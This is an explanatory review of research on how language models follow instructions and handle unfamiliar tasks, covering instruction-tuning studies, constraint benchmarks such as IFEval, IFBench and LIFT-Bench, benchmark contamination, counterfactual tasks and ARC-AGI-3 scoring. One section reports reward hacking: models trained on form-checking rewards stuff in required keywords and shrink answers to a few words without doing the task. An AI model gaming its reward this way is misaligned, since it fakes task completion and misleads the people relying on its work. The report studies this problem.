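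In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) repeated the design on a much larger scale. With 88 contributors, they assembled 1,616 tasks in 55 languages, each with a written definition and worked examples. They trained Tk-Instruct, a model with 11 billion parameters, on 757 English tasks and tested it on 119 English tasks from categories withheld from training. They also removed any training task drawn from the same dataset as a test task. The test was few-shot, with the task definition and two examples in each prompt.

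Wang and colleagues scored answers out of 100 with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer's. The untuned version of the model scored 30.2, barely more than the 28.5 from copying the answer from one of the examples. GPT-3 scored 45.0, InstructGPT 52.1 and Tk-Instruct 62.0. They also trained a model directly on the 119 test tasks, with 1,000 examples of each, and it scored 74.3. Training on other tasks thus closed 72 per cent of the gap between the untuned model and the one trained on the test tasks.

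T0 scored 32.3 on the same test, only about two points above the untuned model. Wang and colleagues suspect that their long definitions differed too much from the prompts T0 was trained on. If so, a model can generalise to new kinds of task and still perform poorly when given a new style of instruction.

### Variety in the training tasks

All three teams found that a greater variety of training tasks improved results on withheld ones. Wei and colleagues increased the number of training clusters from one to seven. Average performance on three withheld clusters rose with every addition except sentiment analysis and showed no sign of levelling off. When Sanh and colleagues increased the number of training datasets from 39 to 49 and then to 55, the median score rose each time on all five datasets they compared. Wang and colleagues found that scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number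 of tasks, so going from 100 tasks to 200 would help about as much as going from 200 to 400.

Adding examples of the same tasks helped much less. Wang and colleagues found that performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, which would be very few for learning most tasks from scratch. The models seem to have learned something general about how instructions relate to answers, and new tasks helped them learn this more than extra examples of old tasks did. The small transformers trained on dice rolls depended on variety in the same way.

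The results on model size conflict. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning improved performance on withheld tasks at 68 and 137 billion weights but hurt it at 8 billion and below. They suggested that learning some forty training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. Sanh and colleagues, however, found gains at 3 billion weights. Their proposed explanations were more varied prompts and a different form of pretraining, in which the model learned to fill in missing words. Wang and colleagues found that performance rose steadily with size, but that a greater variety of training tasks could make up for a smaller model. A model with 3 billion weights trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4, and a smaller one trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0. Small models can therefore learn to generalise in this way too, and the threshold that Wei and colleagues found was probably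 a feature of their models and data.

Skill learned from one form of instruction does not fully carry over to another. In further tests with the 3-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues trained one version on task definitions and another on pairs of examples. The version trained on definitions scored 45.0 when given definitions and 36.4 when given two examples instead. The version trained on examples scored 49.3 with examples but only 22.4 with definitions. A version trained on both performed well with either. This is consistent with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models use partly different attention heads for descriptions and examples.

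### Constraints that a program can check

Overlap with a reference answer is a loose measure of whether a model followed instructions. If a user asks for at most three sentences, a five-sentence answer does not comply, even if it is otherwise good. IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, tests such requirements directly. Each of its 541 prompts combines a task with one to three constraints, such as a length limit or a list of words to include. The constraints come from 25 templates, and a short program checks each one. By mid-2025, many models scored above 80 per cent, including some with only 2 billion weights.

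Those scores could reflect a general ability to follow constraints, or training on the 25 templates. The second is a realistic possibility because at least one developer has described generating training data from IFEval's own list. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) therefore wrote 58 new constraints and attached them to real chatbot requests that had not been publicly released. Their benchmark, IFBench, has 300 prompts with one or two constraints each. One constraint is to write two statements for every question, and another is to write every nth word in French, with n given in the prompt. People checked that each constraint made sense for its request.

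Scores fell sharply on IFBench. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet, among the leading models at the time, all scored below 50 per cent. The open model Tülu 3, with 8 billion weights, scored 82.4 on IFEval and 28.9 on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints for IFBench, which must explain part of the drop. Keeping count of sentence types while writing is harder than ending an answer after three sentences, whether or not a model has been trained on either task.

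They then tried to improve the models with reinforcement learning, using the checking programs to give rewards. The training prompts contained IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none of them in IFBench, so IFEval measured performance on familiar constraints and IFBench on unfamiliar ones. The table shows the effect on three models that were already instruction-tuned.

| Model | IFEval, before and after | IFBench, before and after | Gap, before and after |
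|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 (8 billion weights) | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | 55.6 → 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion weights) | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | 43.4 → 43.2 |
| OLMo 2 | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | 45.0 → 29.9 |

All three models improved substantially on constraints they had never practised, so the training generalised. The gap remained wide, though, and hardly changed for Qwen2.5. Results on unfamiliar constraints were mostly better when the team started from models that had only been pretrained and had them write out their reasoning before answering. These versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 reached about 54 per cent on IFBench, with a gap of 34 points. The 29 training constraints also covered skills that IFBench tests, such as counting and copying, so the improvement is good evidence of transfer to new constraints but weaker evidence of transfer to new skills.

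The choice of training method mattered less for unfamiliar constraints than for familiar ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with preference tuning on the same prompts. Starting from a preference-tuned Tülu 3, reinforcement learning led by ten points on IFEval, which has the familiar constraints (89.7 to 79.7), but by only about one point on IFBench, which has the unfamiliar ones (30.6 to 29.3). Testing only on IFEval would have overstated how much reinforcement learning improved instruction following.

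A model can also be tested on a familiar constraint with unfamiliar values. In another experiment, the team trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20, changing the ranges of other numerical constraints in the same way. It did worse than a model trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as the one trained only on the test range, and often better, so variety in training helped here as it did with whole tasks.

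### Many instructions at once

Real requests often contain several constraints, and the chance of meeting them all falls quickly as their number grows. Suppose that a model meets each constraint 90 per cent of the time, and that success on one does not affect the others. It then meets three constraints together about 73 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and ten together about 35 per cent of the time. It therefore fails most requests with ten constraints, even though it is no worse at any single one.

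Pyatkin and colleagues gave five open models prompts with up to five constraints. The best model, Qwen-72B, met every constraint in 26 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-405B did so in 21 per cent. Of the answers that met every constraint, 54 per cent were to prompts with one constraint and only 2 per cent to prompts with five. A model that met each constraint independently 44 per cent of the time would give similar results. If the prompts were evenly divided among one, two, three, four and five constraints, about 15 per cent of its answers would be fully correct, and of these, 57 per cent would be to prompts with one constraint and 2 per cent to prompts with five. The assumption of independence cannot be exactly right, because the models tended to succeed on the same easy prompts and fail on the same hard ones.

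This arithmetic leaves out the possibility that a model becomes worse at each constraint as others are added. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *LIFT* with much newer models. Their benchmark, LIFT-Bench, has 784 prompts, each asking for a document on a given topic. Most prompts include an outline and attach constraints to particular sections. For example, a section on the history of the ice hockey world championships might have to be in German, use the word "tournament" at least three times and trace the event's origins. Programs check the constraints on form, and a language model judges whether the required content is there. The score is a weighted average of the constraints met, so it falls only if the model meets a smaller proportion of them.

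| Model | Long documents, fewest constraints | Long documents, most constraints | No outline, constraints on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.71 |

As constraints accumulated in documents with an outline, the strongest models' scores fell a little, while those of the small GPT-5 nano fell a lot. Goldstein and colleagues also looked at sections that kept the same number of constraints while more were added elsewhere in the document. With each of three increases, the section's score fell by about 5.5 per cent for GPT-5 nano, 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 0.4 per cent for Kimi K3. Distant instructions therefore interfered with local ones in the small model, but hardly at all in the best large ones.

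A model can have a high average score and still rarely meet every constraint in a long list. If it independently met each of 40 constraints 91 per cent of the time, it would meet all 40 in only about 2 per cent of its documents.

The leading models did worst on prompts with no outline, where every constraint applied to the whole answer. No model scored above 0.85 on these prompts, although they contained far fewer constraints. The number of constraints does not explain the drop, because when Goldstein and colleagues compared only prompts with ten constraints or fewer, every model except Qwen3.8 still scored significantly lower without an outline. This may be because a rule such as "write in capitals" is easier to break somewhere in a whole answer than in one section. The models' ranks also changed, with GPT-5.5 falling from first with outlines to fifth without them. IFEval and IFBench also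 apply their constraints to whole answers, so a model's rank on them may not predict how well it follows instructions for separate parts of a document.

Models with similar averages also had different weak points. Leading models nearly always reproduced the outline and included the required content, but varied on lists, tables, code and capitalisation. On code, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 while three other frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83. The judged scores are probably somewhat generous. When checked against human labels, the judge accepted 45 of 78 failing passages and rejected only 6 of 227 satisfactory ones.

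### Instructions that conflict with a familiar task

In most tests of instruction following, the instruction is compatible with doing the task well. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, asked models to depart from a familiar task's usual goal. The models were told to choose a wrong option on multiple-choice questions, report the opposite sentiment for positive or negative texts, and give twice the correct answer to arithmetic problems. These instructions should be fairly easy for a model that knows the correct answer, but practice on the ordinary task favors giving that answer.

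They first gave each model the ordinary instruction and noted which items it answered correctly. The failure rate is the percentage of those items for which the model still gave the ordinary answer when given the unusual instruction. For example, if a model solves 100 problems, is then asked to double each answer, and gives the original answer to 20 of them, its failure rate is 20 per cent. This separates failure to follow the instruction from failure to solve the problem. The next table shows the rates for five Qwen3.5 models on four of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of the instruction.

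| Weights (billions) | Questions about a passage | Science questions | Film reviews | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 60.7 |
| 2 | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 21.5 |
| 4 | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 19.9 |
| 9 | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 5.2 |
| 27 | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 17.7 |

The smallest model classified 82 per cent of film reviews correctly, but when told to reverse its answers, it left nearly all of them unchanged. Larger models mostly followed the instruction.

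Wording made a large difference to mid-sized models. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points across the three wordings of the same instruction. It must have followed some wordings far more reliably than others.

The arithmetic results are less regular. The two smallest models solved fewer than one in ten MultiArith problems, so their failure rates are based on only a few items. The largest model solved 97 per cent but returned the undoubled answer more often than the model with 9 billion weights. A model can therefore be better at a task and still be more prone to giving the usual answer.

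Farajidizaji and Raina did not test frontier models. The trend suggests that much larger models would seldom fail on tasks this simple, but the MultiArith result makes this less certain. They also cite an earlier finding by Murthy and colleagues that even large instruction-tuned models can fail to follow simple instructions to modify an answer. Their own tests may overstate the problem in ordinary use. They switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning first, and for the multiple-choice and sentiment tasks they read the answer from the first token. The model therefore had to find the right answer and reverse it without writing anything down. The task is easier for a model that can first write "the review is positive, so I should answer negative".

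### Meeting the constraint and neglecting the task

A model can fail in the opposite way, by giving so much weight to the instruction about form that it abandons the task. Reinforcement learning encourages this when the reward depends only on a program that checks the form. In one example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and required at least 972 words, certain keywords and several highlighted passages. The trained model highlighted the required words and repeated them over and over, without attempting the problem.

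This case was extreme, but the tendency was general. GPT-4.1 graded how well answers served the request, ignoring the constraints, and gave the model lower marks after reinforcement learning than before. Tülu 3's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Pyatkin and colleagues tried adding a reward model that used an answer's general quality to raise or lower its reward for meeting a constraint. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score was only 30, compared with 44.6 for the model trained on constraints alone.

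Goldstein and colleagues tracked the same problem while training Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights, on prompts from the earlier team's constraint data. After 180 steps the reward had reached its maximum, and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390 the median was 18 words, and 38 per cent of answers had high scores but fewer than 30 words. Some contained little more than the words or symbols that the constraint required.

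They compared this with training on their own data, where most of the reward depends on constraints, many of them about the content of each section. Answers stayed at several hundred words, and no short answers scored highly. The two kinds of training also had very different effects on benchmark scores.

| Benchmark | Before | After training on form alone | After training that also rewarded content |
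|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

AdvancedIF and ComplexBench test compliance with more complex instructions written by people, and neither training set was modelled on them. Training on form alone slightly lowered scores on both. Goldstein and colleagues emphasise that their own training raised both scores, but the gains were less than one point. The model improved by 40 points on LIFT-Bench, whose prompts come from the same generator as the training data, but barely improved on instructions constructed differently. Rewarding content prevented the collapse into very short answers but did not make this model much better at following instructions in general.

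Transfer was greater within the researchers' own format. Training a larger model, Qwen3-32B, only on prompts with outlines raised its score on prompts without them from 0.60 to 0.81. Training it only on prompts without outlines raised its score on prompts with them from 0.69 to 0.80. The test prompts covered new topics but used the same types of constraint as the training prompts.

### New instructions and new skills

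The held-out-task experiments withheld tasks from instruction tuning, but the models could have learned much of the ability to do them in pretraining. FLAN's tuning took less than 2 per cent as many steps as its pretraining, and in the experiments by Wang and colleagues 64 examples per task were enough. So little training probably taught few new skills, which fits the proposal in *LIMA* that a model gains almost all its abilities in pretraining.

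Sanh and colleagues suspected that pretraining also includes a good deal of direct practice, for example on websites that list trivia questions with their answers. A task withheld from tuning may therefore have appeared in pretraining. Still, the experiments establish that models can follow instructions that were not used in tuning. This is a substantial ability even if, as in people, it draws mostly on existing skills.

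The later tests help to locate particular failures. If a model recognises that a film review is positive but does not follow an instruction to report the opposite, it can judge the review but fails to adjust its answer. When a model fails to write every third word in French, the cause is less clear. It may have given the constraint too little weight, or it may have understood the request and miscounted. A further test could check whether the model can count the words by asking it to pick out every third word of a finished text, though a model that passes might still be unable to count while composing an answer.

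Better performance on IFBench after training on different constraints is evidence that a model can apply counting and copying in combinations it has not practised. It does not show that the model could learn a method absent from its pretraining, such as the rules of an unfamiliar formal system, from a description in the prompt. Testing this would require tasks whose rules, and not just their instructions, are new to the model.

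## Can models do tasks that were designed to be new to them?

Whether a task is new to a model depends on its training data, which most developers do not publish. Even when they do, a search can miss a test item because the training copy uses a different file format or slightly different text. Researchers have worked around this by comparing scores on older and newer tests, giving every model the same practice, altering the rules of familiar tasks, and inventing new games.

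### Leaked items and practice on the same kind of task

Contamination can mean that a model trained on the test questions themselves or on many similar ones. In the first case it can repeat the answers, and in the second it has acquired a real skill, though perhaps one that helps only with that kind of test.

Developers can check training data for leaked test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for identical stretches of text, near-duplicates and similar meanings. This kind of check can catch a reworded test item, but a model could still train on a hundred thousand other school maths problems without any being flagged. Developers can also deliberately choose training text that resembles a test. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*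 (2025) ranked pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and by default kept only the top tenth of the text. A model trained this way need not see any test items, but much more of its training text resembles the test.

Li and Flanigan (2023), in *Task Contamination*, asked how much practice of this kind explained zero-shot and few-shot scores. They argue that a test is no longer zero-shot or few-shot if the pretraining data contain examples of the task. They tested 12 models, from GPT-3 to LLaMA and Vicuna, on 16 classification datasets. In 136 of the 192 model-dataset pairs, the dataset was released before the developer collected the model's training data, and in the other 56 it was released afterwards.

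For each pair, they checked whether the model beat the majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label. If 60 per cent of the reviews in a dataset are positive, always answering "positive" scores 60 per cent. Models beat this baseline significantly more often on the older datasets. On tasks where contamination was impossible, models rarely beat it by a statistically significant margin.

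To test whether the newer datasets were harder, Li and Flanigan looked at the scores of language models fine-tuned on each dataset and found no relation between score and release date. They also found that between two early versions of GPT-3, performance rose on datasets from before 2021 but fell on later ones. A general improvement in following instructions should have raised performance on both.

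Direct evidence was harder to interpret. Vicuna had 33 examples of one inference task in its tuning data and performed 10.6 per cent better on that task than LLaMA, the model it was built on. But Alpaca, also built on LLaMA, gained 24.2 per cent on a task with no examples in its tuning data, so practice cannot explain every gain. The models are also several generations old, so their weak results on new datasets are little evidence of what current models can do. The method will stay useful longer than the scores, but it has a known weakness, since anything else that changes over time can produce the same pattern.

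### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) later measured the effect of practice more directly in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They regard such practice as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and compare it to altitude training, which gave some runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

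The team tested 56 pretrained models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. One benchmark was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and the other was GSM8K, which consists of maths word problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, because from about then developers' reports begin to mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. They then fitted the equation

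A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is a model's accuracy, C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise, α is how steeply it rises, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead after allowing for computation. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

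Next they trained every model on the same set of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and about 600,000 maths problems. The newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. The older models improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as one would expect if the newer models had already been trained on similar material.

Changing the question format helped to separate the effect of practice from that of leaked test items. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on HellaSwag and the ARC Challenge, a set of school questions unrelated to the ARC-AGI benchmarks discussed below. These benchmarks usually compare the probabilities a model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question, and in that format the newer models had no lead. When the researchers listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, the newer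 models led by a wide margin. Switching MMLU from multiple choice to comparing probabilities removed the newer models' lead. Leaked answers should have helped in both formats, so the newer models were probably better at multiple-choice questions and did not necessarily know more.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extended the idea to models tuned for mathematical reasoning. Suitable practice problems are hard to find, and in one of the paper's tests the choice of problems changed the score by more than 16 points. Wang and Heckel therefore used the benchmark's own questions without the answers. Reinforcement learning on a single solved example first taught each model the format. The model then attempted every question many times, and the algorithm rewarded whichever answer came up most often. If 10 of 16 attempts ended in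 42, the algorithm rewarded those 10, whether or not 42 was correct.

Before this practice, tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math led the original model by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. Training on test questions could distort the result, so Wang and Heckel repeated the experiment with half the questions held back, and scores on the two halves were nearly the same. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the outputs of a stronger model, kept its lead. Some training therefore seems to add ability that practice on the format cannot.

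These experiments show that high scores on familiar kinds of test are weaker evidence of generality than they appear, and that low scores can understate what a model can do. The untuned Qwen model needed only one correct answer and its own guesses to catch up, so it must already have been able to solve many of the problems. But none of the experiments tested a model on a kind of problem it had never been trained on.

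### Familiar tasks with altered rules

A counterfactual task keeps the general procedure of a familiar task but changes one of its rules. An example is addition in base 9, which uses the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine. In base 10, 35 + 48 is 83. In base 9, 5 + 8 makes thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so one writes 4 and carries 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 is 8, and the answer is 84. Someone who understands carrying can work this out, but anyone who has only memorised sums in base 10 will answer 83.

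In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built 11 pairs of tasks on this principle. They write a task as f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the set of conditions the task assumes. For addition, x is a pair of numbers and w includes the base. If the task is equally hard under the usual and unusual conditions, the drop in score under the unusual ones shows how much the model depends on the usual ones. The unusual conditions in other pairs included a version of the programming language Python that counts positions from one instead of zero, chess with the knights and bishops swapped, guitar chords on a retuned instrument, and objects drawn upside down.

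A model might fail because it ignored the altered rule. To check, the team asked a much easier question under the same rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10). A model that answers this correctly but adds incorrectly has taken in the rule but failed to apply it throughout the addition.

The team tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, an early version of Claude and PaLM 2. Scores fell substantially on the altered tasks, even though GPT-4 usually passed the comprehension checks. In some arithmetic tests, they fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. Models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap on addition problems but didn't close it.

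Most scores on the altered tasks were still better than chance, and models that did well on an ordinary task tended to do well on its altered version. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. They acknowledge that the gap may be misleading in either direction. Some altered tasks may be harder in themselves, as when a musician has to recall a tune in its usual key and then transpose it. But the training data surely contain some base-9 arithmetic, so the gap might be larger for a truly unfamiliar rule. People may also do worse at first under unusual rules, though the researchers expect them to manage given enough time.

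Since 2023, developers have started training models to reason at length before answering, but this does not automatically remove the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) tested two models that had been trained with reinforcement learning, using problems whose premises contradicted familiar facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent in the 7-billion-weight model and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent in the 3-billion-weight model. The models' written reasoning reverted to what they remembered. Both models are small, though, and larger models followed unusual instructions much more reliably in Farajidizaji and Raina's tests.

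Researchers still use arithmetic for this purpose. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes problems in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 on numbers of up to ten digits. Longer numbers make the comparison more informative. Base 10 has only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, so a model could have seen every sum, but it has about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers. A model that reliably adds ten-digit numbers must be using some procedure, and changing the base tests whether that procedure is general. It is still unclear how large the gap between bases is for frontier models, and the best evidence on how they handle unfamiliar rules comes from a different kind of test.

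### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposed in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets. If two players become equally skilled at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

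This is why he gives little weight to a skill that a developer produces with training data. With enough practice material, a developer can raise a system's score on almost any well-defined task, and the score then reflects the money and ingenuity that went into preparation. Deep Blue is an extreme case, because its engineers built its chess into the hardware.

Someone who only wants a task done can reasonably say that it doesn't matter how the machine learned it. Wu and colleagues agree that a model limited to the ordinary version of a task would still be useful. Chollet's definition matters for predicting what happens when the task changes. But it is hard to apply because one has to decide which experience to count. An adult trying a new puzzle, for example, has decades of experience handling objects and a brain shaped by evolution.

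Chollet's answer, released with the paper, was ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark that relies only on "core knowledge", such as the ideas that objects persist and that some things are inside others. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. In a simple task, the rule might be that loose squares drop to the bottom of the grid.

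The winner of a 2020 competition on the benchmark solved about 20 per cent of the private tasks by brute force, searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores remained low until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). That year a competition entry reached 53.5 per cent with test-time training, which further adjusts a model's weights in response to the test task itself. OpenAI's o1 and o3 then made progress by reasoning at length before answering. In March 2025 Chollet's organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, released ARC-AGI-2, whose tasks need more steps and take people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original tasks.

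In the paper that introduced its third benchmark, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation describes how practice can undermine even a test with secret items. A developer can have a model invent and solve thousands of similar puzzles, check the solutions with a program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. With millions of such puzzles, few secret items will be very different from something in training. The foundation believes that this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. As evidence, it cites the written reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received grids of bare numbers and referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the benchmark's colours, though the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark. This shows that the model knew the puzzle format, but not how much of its score came from that familiarity.

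### Games with no instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation released in March 2026, replaces the grids with short computer games. A game proceeds as follows.

1. The software sends the model a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The prompt tells the model that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. It does not explain the rules or what counts as winning.
2. The model chooses an action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until it acts, so quick reactions don't help.
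3. The software returns the new grid. By comparing it with the old one, the model can work out what the action did, for example that a key moves a block until it meets a wall.
4. The model has to infer the goal from what it sees. An empty outline the same shape as the block might suggest that the block belongs there, but only trying it will tell.
5. When the model reaches the winning state, the next level begins. The first level is easy and serves as a tutorial. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder puzzles.

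To make the games new, the designers excluded letters, numbers and cultural conventions such as green for "go". They also checked for pairs of games that were too similar, meaning that one program could solve both and was no more than half the combined length of two separate solutions. For example, two games that each need 200 lines of code are too similar if a single 200-line program solves both. Random play had to succeed on a level no more than once in 10,000 tries, with some exceptions for tutorial levels. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, half of them for testing commercial models. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanics.

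In almost every experiment described so far, somebody told or showed the model what to do. In ARC-AGI-3, the model has to discover the task before it can carry it out, which instructability doesn't cover. A model that follows instructions perfectly might be unable to start these games, and one that plays them well might follow instructions poorly, so success in one is weak evidence of success in the other.

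People can also supply some of the missing instruction through the harness. The official prompt contains little beyond "Your goal is to win," but *VISTA* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to build a compact model of the game, state what it expects before each move, and revise its notes afterwards. These instructions give the model a method of investigation that it would otherwise have to adopt on its own, though they don't reveal any particular game's rules.

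The games may not mainly test discovery. *DiG-bench* (2026) rewrote the logic of five public games using short strings of text instead of grids. People needed fewer steps than models on the original games, but the paper did not find this advantage in the text versions. Handling a grid may therefore account for part of the models' difficulty. The comparison is imperfect because some of the puzzles are inherently spatial and text could not reproduce them exactly.

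### How the games are scored

The score depends on how many actions the model takes, because exploring a game requires actions. For each level, the human baseline *h* is the median number of actions among the human testers who completed it. If *a* is the number of actions the model takes to complete the level, its level score is (*h*/*a*)², capped slightly above 1. For example, if the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, its score is (20/40)², or 25 per cent. The model scores zero on any level it does not complete.

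Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. A model that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. If it takes twice as many actions as the baseline on each of those levels, it scores 10 per cent. A low score can come from failing to work out a game or from working it out slowly.

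### From under 1 per cent to 99.9 per cent

When the benchmark came out, no frontier model could play it. The March figures in the table come from the foundation's revised paper, published in April.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Games | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Private | Official | 0.50 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Official | 7.8 |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official | 13.3 |
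| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's | 38.3 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Private | Official | 30.16 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Private | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

The harness explains much of the difference between some of these rows. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, this limit leaves room for only about 40 grids.

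OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's reasoning from one action to the next, and it stopped deleting old messages and used compaction instead, in which the software summarises a long conversation and the model continues from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. Neither setting contains any information about the games, and OpenAI uses both in its ordinary products.

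GPT-6 Astra's two scores reflect the same difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter. Its best result, 99.9 per cent, came at a lower setting. It still scored 96.7 per cent with the Provider Adapter when reasoning was set to "none", which suggests that keeping track of earlier work mattered more than how long the model reasoned about each move.

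The Standard harness gives every developer's model the same conditions, so it is better for ranking them. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Provider Adapter is closer to how people use the model. It also seems fairer for comparing the model with people, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after every move.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, did this when they set Astra's 99.9 per cent beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent. But TNW's title gives the harness too much credit. GPT-5.6 Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3 per cent, and it was playing the easier public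 games. The better harness let Astra use an ability that was much weaker in the earlier model.

Other harnesses provide more than memory. In one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero without a harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University that let it run its own programs on the record of past moves. In another game, it scored zero with and without the harness. The foundation concluded that harnesses built around a few known games do not transfer reliably to others. Strands Agents, the developer of an open-source harness, reports 99.95 per cent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 per cent. The two scores are comparable only if they come from the same games. Even a program that replays recorded human moves can score 100 per cent on the public games, so the foundation keeps public scores off its official leaderboard.

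Astra kept notes on object positions, the rules it had inferred and its unfinished plans, in a compressed notation of its own. With a harness that let it run code, it built tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, then added one for combat and another to handle moving patrols, and used a further one to check its predictions against what happened. This looks much more like working out a game's rules than recalling them. However, ARC Prize notes that the human testers had no such tools.

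### What does the human baseline represent?

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games. This refers to people collectively, and a typical person would not necessarily finish every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation accepted it if at least two completed every level. Many games had six or more successful players.

The baseline for a level also leaves out everyone who failed it. If four of ten testers complete a level, the baseline is the number of actions taken by the third most efficient of the four. Squaring lowers slower players' scores further, so someone who finishes every level but takes one and a half times the baseline number of actions scores only 44 per cent. OpenAI estimates from the records of official test sessions that the average human tester scored 48 per cent. OpenAI has an interest in a lower human figure, but an average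 well below 100 per cent is unsurprising given how the baseline is calculated.

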